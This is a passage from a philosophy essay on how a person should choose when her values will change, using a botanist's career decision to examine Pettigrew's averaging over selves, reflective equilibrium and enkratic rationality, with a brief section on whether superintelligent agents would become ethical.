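The One True Utility Solution would provide such a standard only if Marit's beliefs about what is valuable had changed, and on the present reading they haven't. Pettigrew compares a person to a group to explain why values need different treatment from beliefs. If the members of a group all want the same things, one of them can decide for the group by listening to everyone's opinions about the facts, forming her own view and acting on it. Nobody can complain of unfairness, because everyone wanted her to get the facts right. But if the members want different things and she goes by her own wants, the others can complain that she ignored theirs. Pettigrew thinks a person's earlier and later selves could make the same complaint.

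### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew therefore treats a person as a collective whose members are her selves at different times. The present self is like a company's chief executive, who makes decisions for the company for a while and then hands over to a successor. Each self's *local utilities* measure what it values. The present self should choose by *decision-making utilities*, which are a weighted average of the local utilities of past, present and future selves. It uses its own beliefs throughout, since these already take the beliefs of later selves into account.

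Suppose Marit's present self gives surveying a utility of 10 and teaching 2, and her later self will give surveying 2 and teaching 9. Leave her past selves aside for now. If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, the decision-making utilities are

surveying: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

teaching: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w.

Teaching wins when 9 − 7w is greater than 2 + 8w, which means that w must be less than 7/15, or about 0.47.

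| Weight of present self | Surveying | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 9 |

The numbers are the same as when Marit was learning which of two hypotheses about her values was true. In that case, she switched to teaching when the probability of the second hypothesis passed 8/15. Here, she switches when the weight she gives her later self passes 8/15. A dull day in the field raised that probability, but it doesn't raise the weight. Even if Marit could predict exactly how she will feel about both posts for the rest of her life, she would still have to decide how much her later feelings should count now.

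One might object that there is nothing to average, because Marit's present utilities already give her later values as much weight as she wants. Pettigrew would accept this if he were a constructivist about utility, but he is a realist and distinguishes what Marit values now from the values she should use when deciding for her whole life. A critic who rejects that distinction could still treat the average as advice about how to form a preference.

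The result would be different if Marit's values shifted only when she taught. Surveying would then be worth 10 to her both now and later, while teaching would be worth 2 now and 9 later, so surveying would score higher whatever the weights. Marit could still truthfully say, "If I teach, I'll be glad I did," because as a teacher she would give teaching 9 and surveying 2. Pettigrew thinks people who choose for that reason make the wrong comparison. In his view, Marit should compare the 9 her teaching self would give teaching with the 10 her surveying self would give surveying.

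His example is Deborah, who has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but that is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The threshold depends on putting both sets of utilities on the same scale, as when Marit averaged over hypotheses. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has questioned whether this is possible for different selves. Doubling the later self's utilities to 4 and 18 would not change its preferences, but teaching would then score higher whenever the present self's weight was below 7/11, or about 0.64. Equal weights would therefore favour teaching instead of surveying.

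A simple remedy is to give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. Pettigrew rejects this rule because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome and gets a utility of 0, which raises the utility of outcomes above it, such as eating a lemon ice cream, even though he doesn't value ice cream any more than before.

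Pettigrew's own method is to compare changes in value over time with differences in value at one time. Marit might judge that surveying's value to her will fall by as much as the present gap between surveying and teaching. That gap is 8, so surveying will fall from 10 to 2. Suppose herbarium work is now worth 3 to her. If she also judges that teaching will rise by the present gap between surveying and herbarium work, which is 7, then teaching will rise from 2 to 9. Two comparisons like these are enough to put the values of her present and future selves on the same scale. People can probably make such comparisons more reliably when looking back on a change, but Marit has to make them in advance.

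She doesn't need a common zero point if her later values will be the same whichever post she takes, because adding 3 to all her later utilities would raise both posts equally. But if only teaching would change her values, the zero point matters. Adding 3 to the utilities of her teaching self would raise that self's value for teaching to 12 and leave the value of surveying at 10. She would then choose teaching if her present self had a weight below 0.2, whereas before she would have chosen surveying at any weight.

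The average can also depend on how finely Marit describes the outcomes, a version of an objection that Matthias Hild raised to averaging in groups. Suppose her later self would give teaching 12 if her pupils were keen and 2 if they were bored. As a teacher she will be 70% confident that they are keen, so she will value teaching as a whole at 9. She now thinks that teachers flatter themselves about this and puts the chance at 30%. Suppose also that her present self has a weight of 0.4 and gives teaching 2 either way. If she treats teaching as a single outcome, she uses her later self's 9 and the average is 6.2. If she instead averages the values for keen and bored pupils separately and then applies her present 30%, teaching is worth 3.8. Surveying is worth 5.2, so she should teach under the first description and survey under the second.

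Pettigrew responds that Marit should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will care about, and then apply her present beliefs. This favours the second figure and the survey post. The remedy is consistent, but it requires her to know now about everything she will ever care about.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds very few rational constraints on the weights, but he offers considerations that people might take into account. Most are drawn from Parfit's view that a person has reason to care more about selves to whom she is more closely connected. Selves are connected if they share memories and beliefs or have similar values. A past self may also deserve some weight because, as Pettigrew suggests elsewhere, people may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put them where they are. For example, Marit's younger self might have spent years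 on unpaid fieldwork and so gained the expertise that would now make her a good teacher.

Giving every self equal weight, though it may look fairer, can favor learning to approve of oppression over fighting it. Suppose someone could do either in her own society. If she fights the oppression, her past, present and future selves each value the result at 4. If she adapts, her past and present selves value the result at 2, but her future self, who has come to approve, values it at 9. The average is 4 for fighting and about 4.3 for adapting. Pettigrew calls such conclusions monstrous in some cases and notes that even in milder ones we might accuse the person of selling out. With equal weights, the result also depends on how Marit counts her selves. If the posts last ten years, her values shift after the first year, and each year's self has the same weight, her present self gets only 0.1 and teaching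 scores higher, by 8.3 to 2.8.

Giving less weight to selves with distant values avoids these results. It also prevents a future self from getting its way just by wanting something intensely, since more extreme values are further from the present ones. But Marit's later values are nearly the reverse of her present ones, so the method would give them little weight. It would therefore protect her present goal most strongly when she will later care about it least.

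Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes a similar point using one of Pettigrew's examples. Fernando can commit 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now but knows that after retiring he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, because his present self deserves more weight. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because its values are morally better.

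Burri recognises that Pettigrew could add moral quality to his list of considerations. But if people can always add considerations to reach the verdict they find reasonable, the theory gives them little guidance. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better. Pettigrew himself says that what people owe their other selves leaves "a lot of wiggle room". The calculation does narrow Marit's question from which self is right to whether her present self deserves more or less than 7/15 of the weight.

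### Choosing on other people's evidence

Marit has tried both jobs, but she has never had the values she will have in a few years. She could ask botanists who went through the same change how much they came to value teaching. Pettigrew recommends something similar to prospective parents. Suppose 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12. Someone with no better evidence could use these percentages as probabilities, which would give parenthood an expected utility of −0.8.

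Paul objects that a person who chooses this way sets aside her own perspective and relies on data about strangers, so the choice isn't authentically hers. Paul suggests that she decide instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, even if it turns out to be unpleasant.

Pettigrew replies that people use the data because it tells them something about themselves. Marit would consult other botanists to find out what she is likely to care about, whereas someone who settles a moral question by following convention may learn nothing about what she herself thinks is right. Pettigrew also objects that Paul's proposal leaves out most of what matters to people. If they may ignore everything except the value of discovery, they could just as well ignore everything except moral value.

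The philosopher Sarah Moss worries instead that such statistics don't give people knowledge. Figures for all parents may not hold for adoptive parents, or for parents with little family support, and a person making an important decision can't ignore those differences. Pettigrew answers that if someone can't rule out such differences, her probabilities aren't even justified, which is reason enough not to rely on them. He thinks she can still form justified probabilities from statistics if she takes the differences into account. Marit should therefore give more weight to what happened to field botanists like her than to surveys of teachers in general.

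These replies answer the complaint about evidence, but a person could also feel alienated by the weights given to past and future selves. If Marit had to give her self of twenty years ago and her self fifty years from now the same weight as her present self, she might not recognise the resulting decision as her own. Pettigrew considers this a good reason to deny that rationality requires equal weights.

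### Whether an averaging agent has one objective

A weighted average of utility functions is itself a utility function, so at any given moment Marit's decision-making utilities form a single one. If she maximises its expected value, her preferences obey the axioms. But recording species is no longer her only objective, because she will record fewer species for the sake of something she doesn't yet value. An agent that cared only about the count would give its later self weight only where that helped it record more species.

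Whether the averaged function stays the same over time depends on the weights. Suppose Marit always weights her selves before and after the shift equally. Surveying is then worth 6 and teaching 5.5 in both March and September, so she never pays to switch. In this sense she has a fixed objective. But she will stay in the survey post after the shift, even though surveying is then worth only 2 to her and teaching 9, because a self that no longer exists preferred it.

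Suppose instead that she always gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever self is making the decision. In March surveying is worth 6.8 and teaching 4.8, so she pays for the survey post. In September her earlier self has a weight of only 0.4. Surveying is now worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2,

and teaching is worth

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2.

She pays to switch, just as she did when she followed only the values she had at the time. Pettigrew accepts that his solution will often make people exploitable in this way. This is one reason he needs his argument that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational.

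Marit applies the same rule in March and September, but the rule isn't a fixed objective, because the numbers it assigns to outcomes depend on which self is choosing. In March she would even pay to stop herself from switching in September, when switching will be the right choice under the same rule. A theorist can represent her with one utility function in March and another in September, but the weights that connect them have to come from outside expected utility theory.

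## Revising a goal by reflective equilibrium

Marit could not work out from expected utility theory how much weight to give her present self and how much to give the self who will love teaching. She could instead ask which goal fits best with the other things she thinks worthwhile. Many philosophers approach such questions by seeking reflective equilibrium between principles and considered judgements.

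### How the method works

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, trace the method to Nelson Goodman, who wanted to explain in 1955 how anyone could justify the rules of logic. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular, but he thought that the resulting agreement was all the justification that rules or inferences needed. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in 1971. With later additions by Norman Daniels, the method has roughly five steps:

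1. Collect considered judgements. Rawls left out judgements that people make when they are badly informed, frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He also left out those they hold with little confidence.
2. State general principles that would explain these judgements.
3. Look for conflicts between the principles and the judgements.
4. Remove each conflict by changing one side or the other. Even the firmest judgements are only "provisional fixed points".
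5. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and then adjust everything again.

Someone who makes only small corrections to her first judgements reaches a *narrow* equilibrium. Rawls and Daniels recommended *wide* equilibrium, which includes the fifth step, although Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument.

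Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that the American economic system is unjust, but sets this belief aside because she may hold it out of envy. She also believes that hard work deserves a reward, which conflicts with her belief that nobody is responsible for their choices. She trusts her ethical views more than her metaphysics, so she keeps a modified version of the belief about reward, that hard work entitles people to one. Background theories can therefore also be overridden when they conflict with ethical beliefs.

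### Three places Marit could end up

Marit begins with four judgements:

- The week she spent listing the plants of a doomed meadow was a week well spent.
- Finding twelve common weeds in a car park is worth less than finding one orchid that nobody knew was there.
- The afternoon she taught a class to tell sedges from grasses was as worthwhile as a good day's surveying.
- The whole survey is a waste of time.

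She formed the last of these during a row with her funder, so she sets it aside. Her principle is that her work goes better the more species she records. This explains the value of the meadow week but conflicts with her judgements about the orchid and the sedges. She could remove the conflicts in at least three ways.

*She drops the goal.* She adopts the principle that botanical work is worth whatever it adds to people's understanding of plants. This principle explains all three remaining judgements, because the meadow list preserved knowledge, the orchid was a discovery, and her pupils learned something. She now treats the count as a means to that understanding, and she takes the teaching post.

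*She narrows the goal* to recording plants that would otherwise go unrecorded. This fits the meadow and the orchid, and she decides that the afternoon with the sedges was delightful but not important. Suppose other botanists would find 10 of the survey post's 12 species anyway, while nobody else would record the 3 near the school. Teaching would then add 3 such records and surveying would add 2, so she takes the teaching post for the sake of the records.

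*She discounts the feeling.* Suppose she learns that ecologists in her region can measure a decline in common plants only if someone recorded them while they were still common. She concludes that she preferred the orchid out of snobbery, that she was bored because she was working alone, and that she thought highly of the sedge afternoon because her pupils applauded. She keeps the goal and takes the survey post.

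Each result is coherent. In the third, Marit continues work that bores her, and her other beliefs support her goal more than they did when she started. Her ends can therefore support one another even if she does not follow her feelings.

### Whether a feeling can count as a judgement

Marit's ratings of 2 and 9 were not on her list. Whether they belong there depends on how strictly she applies Rawls's conditions.

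David Lewis would have let any opinion count in reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people have not reached a real equilibrium if their theories conflict with what they can't help thinking when they stop doing philosophy. If Marit finds the work pointless every morning in the field, her third result would fail his test, however well she argued for it at her desk.

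Joseph Raz objected to excluding judgements that people hold with little confidence. Such a judgement is likely to be given up when it conflicts with others, but that is no reason to exclude it from the start. The encyclopedia's example is someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If this person excludes the attraction, reflection may never correct the commitments. Marit's vague sense that surveying isn't worth her time could likewise be the only thing that can correct a goal she has held for twenty years.

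The case against including the ratings is that a feeling is not yet a judgement about what is worthwhile. A principle can contradict the claim that surveying isn't worth doing, but it can't contradict a flat mood. Rawls also sets aside judgements made by people who stand to gain from the answer. This seems to count against Marit's opinion of surveying, because her life would be pleasanter if she decided to give it up. But Rawls designed that condition for questions of justice, where a judge can be impartial. Marit will gain or lose from almost any conclusion about how to spend her own life, so applying the condition strictly would leave her almost nothing to reflect on.

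It seems best to treat the feeling as evidence for a judgement. If Marit has checked her boredom for other causes and calmly concludes that surveying isn't worth doing, that conclusion can go on the list. The boredom itself belongs with the background facts, along with any theory she has about what boredom indicates.

This arrangement could lead her to count the same boredom twice. Daniels tried to prevent this with an *independence constraint*, which requires background theories to rest on different judgements from those that already support the principle. If Marit thinks boredom reveals worthlessness only because surveying bores her and seems worthless, that theory adds nothing to her case against surveying. It would add something if her boredom had been a good sign of worthlessness elsewhere, for instance if a committee that bored her later turned out to achieve nothing.

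### Reasoning about what to want for its own sake

Reflective equilibrium assumes that Marit can have reasons for changing a final goal. Garver's review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* lists familiar maxims that deny this, such as that people deliberate only about means and that reason is the slave of the passions. Petersen (2020) presents the difficulty as a dilemma in *Machines learning values*. If Marit changes her final goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, as Häggström argued, but if she changes it for no reason, the change is arbitrary and she has learned nothing.

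Henry Richardson, whose book Garver was reviewing, answers that people can reason about a final goal by making it more specific. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he argues that they should choose the version that fits best with all their other ends. They can make this choice without appealing to a higher goal. Marit's aim of recording as many species as possible leaves open whether hybrids count, and whether a plant has been recorded if nobody reads the record. If she decides that recording a plant means making it known to people, teaching a class to recognise it could count as recording it.

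One could object that Marit would then be replacing her goal rather than clarifying it. Petersen thinks the line between the two is blurred. When Dickens's Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer, we can say that he acquired a new final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involved. Petersen is content to call it learning on either description, because Scrooge has made a vague goal more precise. Unlike Richardson, he thinks there is a deciding standard, which is the overall coherence of the agent's beliefs and goals. But he adds that coherence can't be an agent's only goal, because the agent must already want other things before it can make its wants coherent.

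Michael Smith argued in the 1990s that people can justify desires by fitting them into a more unified set. A reviewer for the Brown Electronic Article Review Service quotes him as writing, "Systematic reasoning creates new underived desires and destroys old." An underived desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Marit might notice that she wants the meadow listed, the orchid found and the pupils taught, and acquire a general desire that people understand plants, which makes sense of all three. The reviewer objects that unifying a set of desires does not make it rationally required, and that many other sets might serve as well. For example, Marit could also unify her desires by ceasing to care about the pupils.

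Smith originally answered that fully rational people would all arrive at the same desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his earlier approach a dead end and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. But he still thinks people can criticise desires for lacking coherence, and he describes a requirement that bears directly on Marit. If imagining something pleases a person because of what the thing is like in itself, coherence requires her to be disposed to bring it about when she believes she can.

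Suppose the thought of a pupil recognising her first sedge pleases Marit in this way, but she has no inclination to teach. By Smith's requirement she is incoherent, even though her preferences obey every axiom of expected utility theory. This is the most direct link so far between felt value and coherence. Marit needn't give up the count, because her disposition to teach can be weaker than her disposition to survey. But it seems she can't coherently be moved by the count alone while she takes this kind of pleasure in something else. Smith accepts the requirement because he thinks that desiring something for its own sake consists partly in being disposed to take pleasure in it and partly in being disposed to pursue it. Someone who thinks pleasure is just a sensation could reject the requirement.

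In *Desire's Own Reasons*, Uku Tooming looks for reasons that apply to desires because of what desires are, as evidence applies to beliefs. He distinguishes satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it. When Marit records her twelfth species of the year, her desire to record twelve is satisfied, but she may feel let down. Tooming argues that a desire is correct, by its own standard, if getting its object would satisfy the person. Reasons for the desire are facts that explain why it would. He thinks this standard fits how desires work, because repeated disappointment normally weakens them, while merely thinking that something is good may not affect them.

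One objection is that disappointment shows only that the person had another desire, which went unsatisfied. Someone disappointed by an ice cream may have wanted something delicious and not gotten it. Tooming replies that this person wanted the ice cream only as a means to something delicious, and his theory concerns things that people want for their own sake. He also considers desires whose results a person won't live to see. Such a desire can be correct if she would be satisfied were she there to see the result, and she can test this in imagination.

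On Tooming's account, as on Millgram's, Marit's feelings about the finished list therefore matter more than the dull days. She can also imagine a botanist using the list in a hundred years. If neither prospect satisfies her, she has a reason to stop wanting to finish it. But Tooming's standard does not fully determine what she should want, because he accepts that people ought not to have some desires that are correct by their own standard.

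These three accounts mostly rely on what Marit already cares about or can already appreciate. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. A student might take a music class to learn to appreciate classical music, which currently puts her to sleep. She can't yet give a music lover's reason for listening, and she knows that her present reasons, such as wanting a good grade, are not the ones she hopes to end up with. Callard argues that such a person can be rational because she treats her reasons as incomplete and works towards better ones.

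On Callard's view, Marit can take a class, notice what experienced teachers care about, and try to see it for herself, without first calculating what teaching will be worth to her later. The same advice could apply to surveying. If Marit suspects that older botanists see something in mosses that she has missed, her boredom may be like the student's sleepiness, and she would have a reason to persist.

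### Whether coherence leads to ethics

Petersen has also argued that reasoning about goals could make a very capable artificial agent ethical. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is replying to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals are independent. His argument runs as follows:

1. Most goals are too vague to write down completely. Someone who tells a machine to maximise paperclips has not said whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper.
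2. The agent must therefore work out what its goal is, and the way to do that is to look for coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs.
3. A coherent agent's plans must fit with the goals of its future selves.
4. Software can copy and divide itself, so such an agent will see no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor.
5. The agent is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so their goals bear on what its own goal is. Those people were shaped by others, whose goals matter too.
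6. An agent that tries to make everyone's goals cohere is reasoning ethically, or something close to it.

Petersen supports the third step with Sharon Street's character Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she must hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks she looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd taste.

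Some followers of Kant think that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. Allan Gibbard replied that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen supplements coherence with beliefs about the blurred boundaries between agents. Those beliefs may not be enough, because Caligula could accept that no sharp line divides him from his victims and still want them to suffer. An agent can also learn why its designers wanted paperclips without coming to share the goals the paperclips were meant to serve.

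The fifth step is more persuasive for someone trying to interpret a vague goal. If Marit took the count from a teacher who hoped that people would protect what they could name, that hope is a good guide to what "recording" was supposed to mean. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### An agent already in equilibrium

Petersen concedes that his argument may not apply to an agent with a simple and precise goal. One such hypothetical agent, the Recorder, cares only about how many species from a fixed checklist it confirms by a fixed DNA test. It has no opinions about meadows, orchids or pupils except those that follow from the count, so it judges twelve weed species to be twelve times as good as one orchid species.

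The Recorder is in reflective equilibrium from the start, because it derives all its judgements from its principle, so they can't conflict with it. It could read every book on ethics without changing its mind, since an argument can change the equilibrium only by persuading the deliberator, and the Recorder has no other commitment that could give it a reason to be persuaded. If it felt bored, it would treat the boredom as another fact about fieldwork, not as a reason to revise its principle.

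Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, agrees with Häggström that an agent which wants only paperclips could reflect on its goal with no motive to change it. Dung answers the objection that people often revise their final goals by replying that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. If so, Marit's species count would not be a final goal. Dung's alternative reply is that people and machines may differ in whether they revise final goals, which would allow the species count to be a final goal that Marit could still revise.

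But the Recorder's equilibrium gives its goal very little support. The judgements that fit its principle are only applications of that principle to cases, so they aren't independent evidence for it. This leaves the goal as isolated as the phone call in Fogal and Risberg's example. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility, but can't make beliefs credible if none of them are to begin with. Catherine Elgin also warns that mutual support may come from "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations".

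Marit is in a different position as long as she thinks the orchid is worth more than the weeds. She may say that the count is her only goal, but she has other commitments that can give her reasons against it.

### Bad starting points and different destinations

Critics complain that the method favours whatever views a person starts with. Richard Brandt saw no reason to think that confidence in a judgement makes it credible. Peter Singer suggested that many moral judgements are left over from discarded religions and from customs that once helped groups survive. If Marit got both her goal and her sense of a good week's work from a funder's rankings, the two would agree, but both might be mistaken.

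Defenders reply that Marit can use this kind of suspicion in a wide equilibrium. Her belief that the funder shaped her judgements is part of her background theory, and it can lead her to give those judgements up. Michael DePaul even allows for conversions, in which someone abandons most of what she started with. Marit could also ask people who have never worked for the funder. Some philosophers recommend using the public's judgements about cases, because these don't depend on the philosopher's own principles.

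These remedies can't help someone who never becomes suspicious. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that a person could follow the method faithfully and still conclude that he should kill people at random. Yuri Cath answers that one or two terrible judgements would not be enough, because the person would drop them when they conflicted with the rest of his views. To reach that conclusion, he would need to start with a whole set of terrible views, and it is less obvious that he would then be unreasonable as well as wrong. So the method can correct isolated errors but not a mistake that runs through everything a person believes.

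Marit's case has already shown that one person can reach several different conclusions by this method. The order in which she considers the items on her list could also affect her conclusion. In one experiment, professional philosophers gave different verdicts depending on the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. She can partly guard against the effect of order by going through her list again in a different order.

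Rawls accepted that there might be no unique equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who disagree should find the point at which they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. Marit can do the same with her three results. The first two keep her judgement about the orchid and the third gives it up, so she should examine whether recording common weeds matters as much as she came to think. If she finds no fault in either decision, Scanlon would call both results justified. In his view, this is a form of pluralism and doesn't make justification relative to whoever is deliberating.

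A harder problem is that many versions of the method don't specify how to adjust conflicting beliefs. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that in some versions a person can even reach equilibrium merely by coming to believe that her principles and judgements agree. Marit could decide that her goal and her views about the orchid had never conflicted. We could call this ad hoc, but under the method she can also revise her standards for what is ad hoc. Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that the method may work best for inquiring into moral questions and learning to justify one's views to others. That would still help Marit, who could at least explain why she had chosen one post over the other.

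### Which reflecting self to trust

Some philosophers give reflection a larger role, holding that what is valuable for Marit just is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. It is then a more serious problem if reflection could lead her to several end points, because on this view there is no independent fact about value for reflection to approach. What is valuable for her depends on how we describe ideal reflection.

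Full information is the usual candidate. But a Marit who knew everything about every plant, pupil and possible life would have a mind so unlike a human one that the actual Marit might not understand what this other Marit wanted, let alone trust her. The order in which Marit received information might also change how it affected her. She might come to love solitude if she spent a year alone on an island before learning about schools, but company if she learned about schools first. And if facts alone don't settle how she should weigh conflicting aims now, more facts may not settle it either.

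Marit could choose the procedure herself, for instance by trusting calm reflection more than excitement. But her present opinions about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken, and this would give them an authority that her other opinions don't have. She could instead ask which procedure her ideal self would choose, but she needs a procedure to identify that self. Nor does it help to ask whether she would approve of a procedure after following it, since she might well approve of the chemist's drug after taking it.

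One reply is that different procedures may lead to much the same values. Even if they don't, nearly all of Marit's possible ideal selves might agree that she shouldn't spend her life counting gravel. She could rule that out while remaining uncertain about surveying and teaching. Another reply is to treat these ideal selves as advisers. Marit can ask what she would think if she were calmer or better informed, and take the answer seriously without being bound by it. Where her advisers disagree, she has to decide what to care about, and her decision partly settles what her values are. This is a plausible account of how people deliberate, but if it is right, reflection doesn't always discover an answer that was already there.

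### When a change of values is legitimate

If reflection can't prove that Marit's new goal is better, she might still ask whether she came to it legitimately, in a way that respects her as someone who can govern her own life. It may be hard to answer this by judging the values she ends up with, because the judgment may depend on whether she uses her old goal or her new one. In the online dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, one participant argues for judging the process instead, because there is no neutral standard for judging the resulting values. The participant draws on political philosophy for ideas of autonomy, and on the philosophy of science for processes that correct errors whatever the starting point.

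We can use this standard to distinguish three ways Marit might come to value teaching. The drug would bypass her reasoning. A funder that secretly manipulated her ratings would rely on her reasoning but give her false evidence. If she changes her goal by reflective equilibrium, she can examine each step, reject it and go back. She can also show someone else the judgements that led her to the new goal.

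One possible test is whether the process would have worked equally well for any goal. The drug fails this test if the chemist could as easily have made her love counting gravel. But people become attached to their home towns in much the same way wherever they grow up, and we don't usually regard that as manipulation. The participant in the dialogue also recognises that a strict standard of autonomy would condemn nearly all parenting, and takes this as a sign that the standard is too strict. People are never free of outside influence, so a good standard has to distinguish between kinds of influence. The participant regards how to do so as an open question.

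The participant also warns against preventing legitimate changes. If Marit's employer kept her away from classrooms so that she would never doubt the count, it would interfere with her autonomy too, even though her values stayed the same. She might do something similar to herself by refusing to consider any judgement that threatened her goal. But if she considers those judgements openly and still finds the count worth pursuing, keeping her goal is as legitimate as changing it might have been.

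## Keeping the goal while feeling or judging that it is not worth it

Suppose Marit has thought it all through and stays in the survey post. She could be in either of two states of mind. Bored Marit finds the work pointless every morning, but after calmly going over her reasons, she judges that the record is worth making. Akratic Marit has concluded that she ought to leave and teach, but intends to keep surveying. A colleague might not be able to tell them apart, since both complain and get up at five.

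Bored Marit's feelings conflict with her judgement, while akratic Marit's intention conflicts with hers. Only akratic Marit lacks agreement of will with judgement.

### The requirement and how to satisfy it

Broome's requirement in *Reasons and rationality* is that a person intend to do what she believes she ought to do. In *Précis* (2015), a summary of his book on the subject, he explains that this "ought" applies to the person herself, takes everything into account, and depends on what she can expect, not on how things turn out. Akratic Marit would not violate the requirement merely by thinking that the school ought to have a botanist, or that there is something to be said for teaching. Broome's exact version also assumes she believes that whether she teaches depends on whether she intends to.

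The requirement concerns intentions, not actions. If Marit intends to leave in August and is working out her notice, she satisfies the requirement even though she is still counting sedges. Broome thinks a person's rationality depends only on her state of mind, so on his view she also satisfies it if she posts her resignation and the letter gets lost.

Philosophers disagree about the form of the requirement. On the *narrow-scope* reading, if Marit believes she ought to teach, then rationality requires her to intend to teach. On the *wide-scope* reading, rationality requires that [if Marit believes she ought to teach, then she intends to teach]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires Ava to intend to do so, but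 on the wide-scope reading she can give up the belief instead.

Akratic Marit therefore has two ways out on the wide-scope reading.

| | Judges that she ought to | Intends to | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored Marit | survey | survey | No |
| Akratic Marit | teach | survey | Yes |
| Akratic Marit, if she changes her intention | teach | teach | No |
| Akratic Marit, if she changes her judgement | survey | survey | No |

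The last row seems to make coherence too easy. Defenders of the narrow-scope reading object that a person can reasonably form an intention because she believes she ought to act, but can't reasonably drop the belief because she lacks the intention. Broome addresses this with separate rules about which attitudes a person may base on others. These rules allow Marit to reason from "I ought to teach" to an intention to teach.

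Coates adds in *The Enkratic Requirement* that a person must base her judgement and her intention on the same considerations. Suppose Marit now judges that she ought to survey because ecologists need the record, but intends to do so because she dreads facing thirty teenagers. Her judgement and intention agree only by luck, and on Coates's view she still violates the requirement.

### Why going against one's judgement is incoherent

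It is hard to say what is wrong with akratic Marit. *Is the Enkratic Principle a Requirement of Rationality?* raises the difficulty that a belief and an intention that clash are not obviously inconsistent. Marit's belief that she ought to teach could be true even if she carries out her intention to survey. There is also no obvious way to exploit her with a series of trades, as the recruitment agency could when her preferences formed a circle.

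According to Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?*, attitudes are incoherent together if it is in their nature that anyone who has them all is disposed to give up at least one on becoming fully aware of having them all. For example, it would sound like a joke if someone said, "I intend to tell my friend today, I can only do it by phoning, and I have no intention of phoning," because a person who could calmly go on like this wouldn't really intend to tell the friend.

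Akrasia is a hard case for Worsnip because people seem able to think clearly that they ought to do something and still not intend to do it. He answers that incoherence comes in degrees. Someone who judges that she ought to teach must have some disposition to intend to teach, but fear or habit can block it. On this view, an akratic Marit is incoherent, but less so than the person with the phone.

One might doubt that akratic Marit really holds the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* discusses someone who freely chooses the option he supposedly thinks is worse, and suggests that he may only believe that most people would call it worse. Marit might likewise be repeating her sister's opinion. But Worsnip thinks that explaining away every such case in this way would stretch the ordinary notion of a judgement too far.

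Bored Marit passes his test easily, because "This feels pointless, but it's worth doing" doesn't sound like a joke. Yao (2015) explains why in *Boredom and the Divided Mind*. She thinks boredom is a bit like perception, in that it can be a fitting or unfitting response to what is in front of a person. But it is a response to whether something is interesting, which is different from whether it is good. People waiting in line to renew a driving licence are right that they should do it and right that it is tedious. Yao contrasts this with Harry Frankfurt's view that people who are bored by something neither care about it nor find it important. If Frankfurt is right, bored Marit has stopped caring about the record, though she could still believe that it is worth making.

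Yao's account seems to fit this case better. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Yao points out that this man would puzzle us more than a stamp collector, even if both hobbies were equally pointless, because counting grass is so dull. Dullness and worthlessness are therefore different faults, and Marit's survey might have only one of them.

### When following one's judgement is the worse course

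Bored Marit is coherent, but Nomy Arpaly has argued that people can be more rational when they act against their best judgement than when they follow it. Her example of Emily resembles Marit's case. Emily has always thought she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she feels restless and unmotivated. The research makes little use of her talents, and she has little in common with the people who thrive there. These are good reasons to leave, and they cause her restlessness, but she never recognizes them as reasons. She leaves on impulse and thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily responded well to her reasons without deliberating about them. *acting rationally* (2019) draws the lesson that someone who feels dissatisfied while deliberating should ask whether a good reason she has overlooked is causing the feeling.

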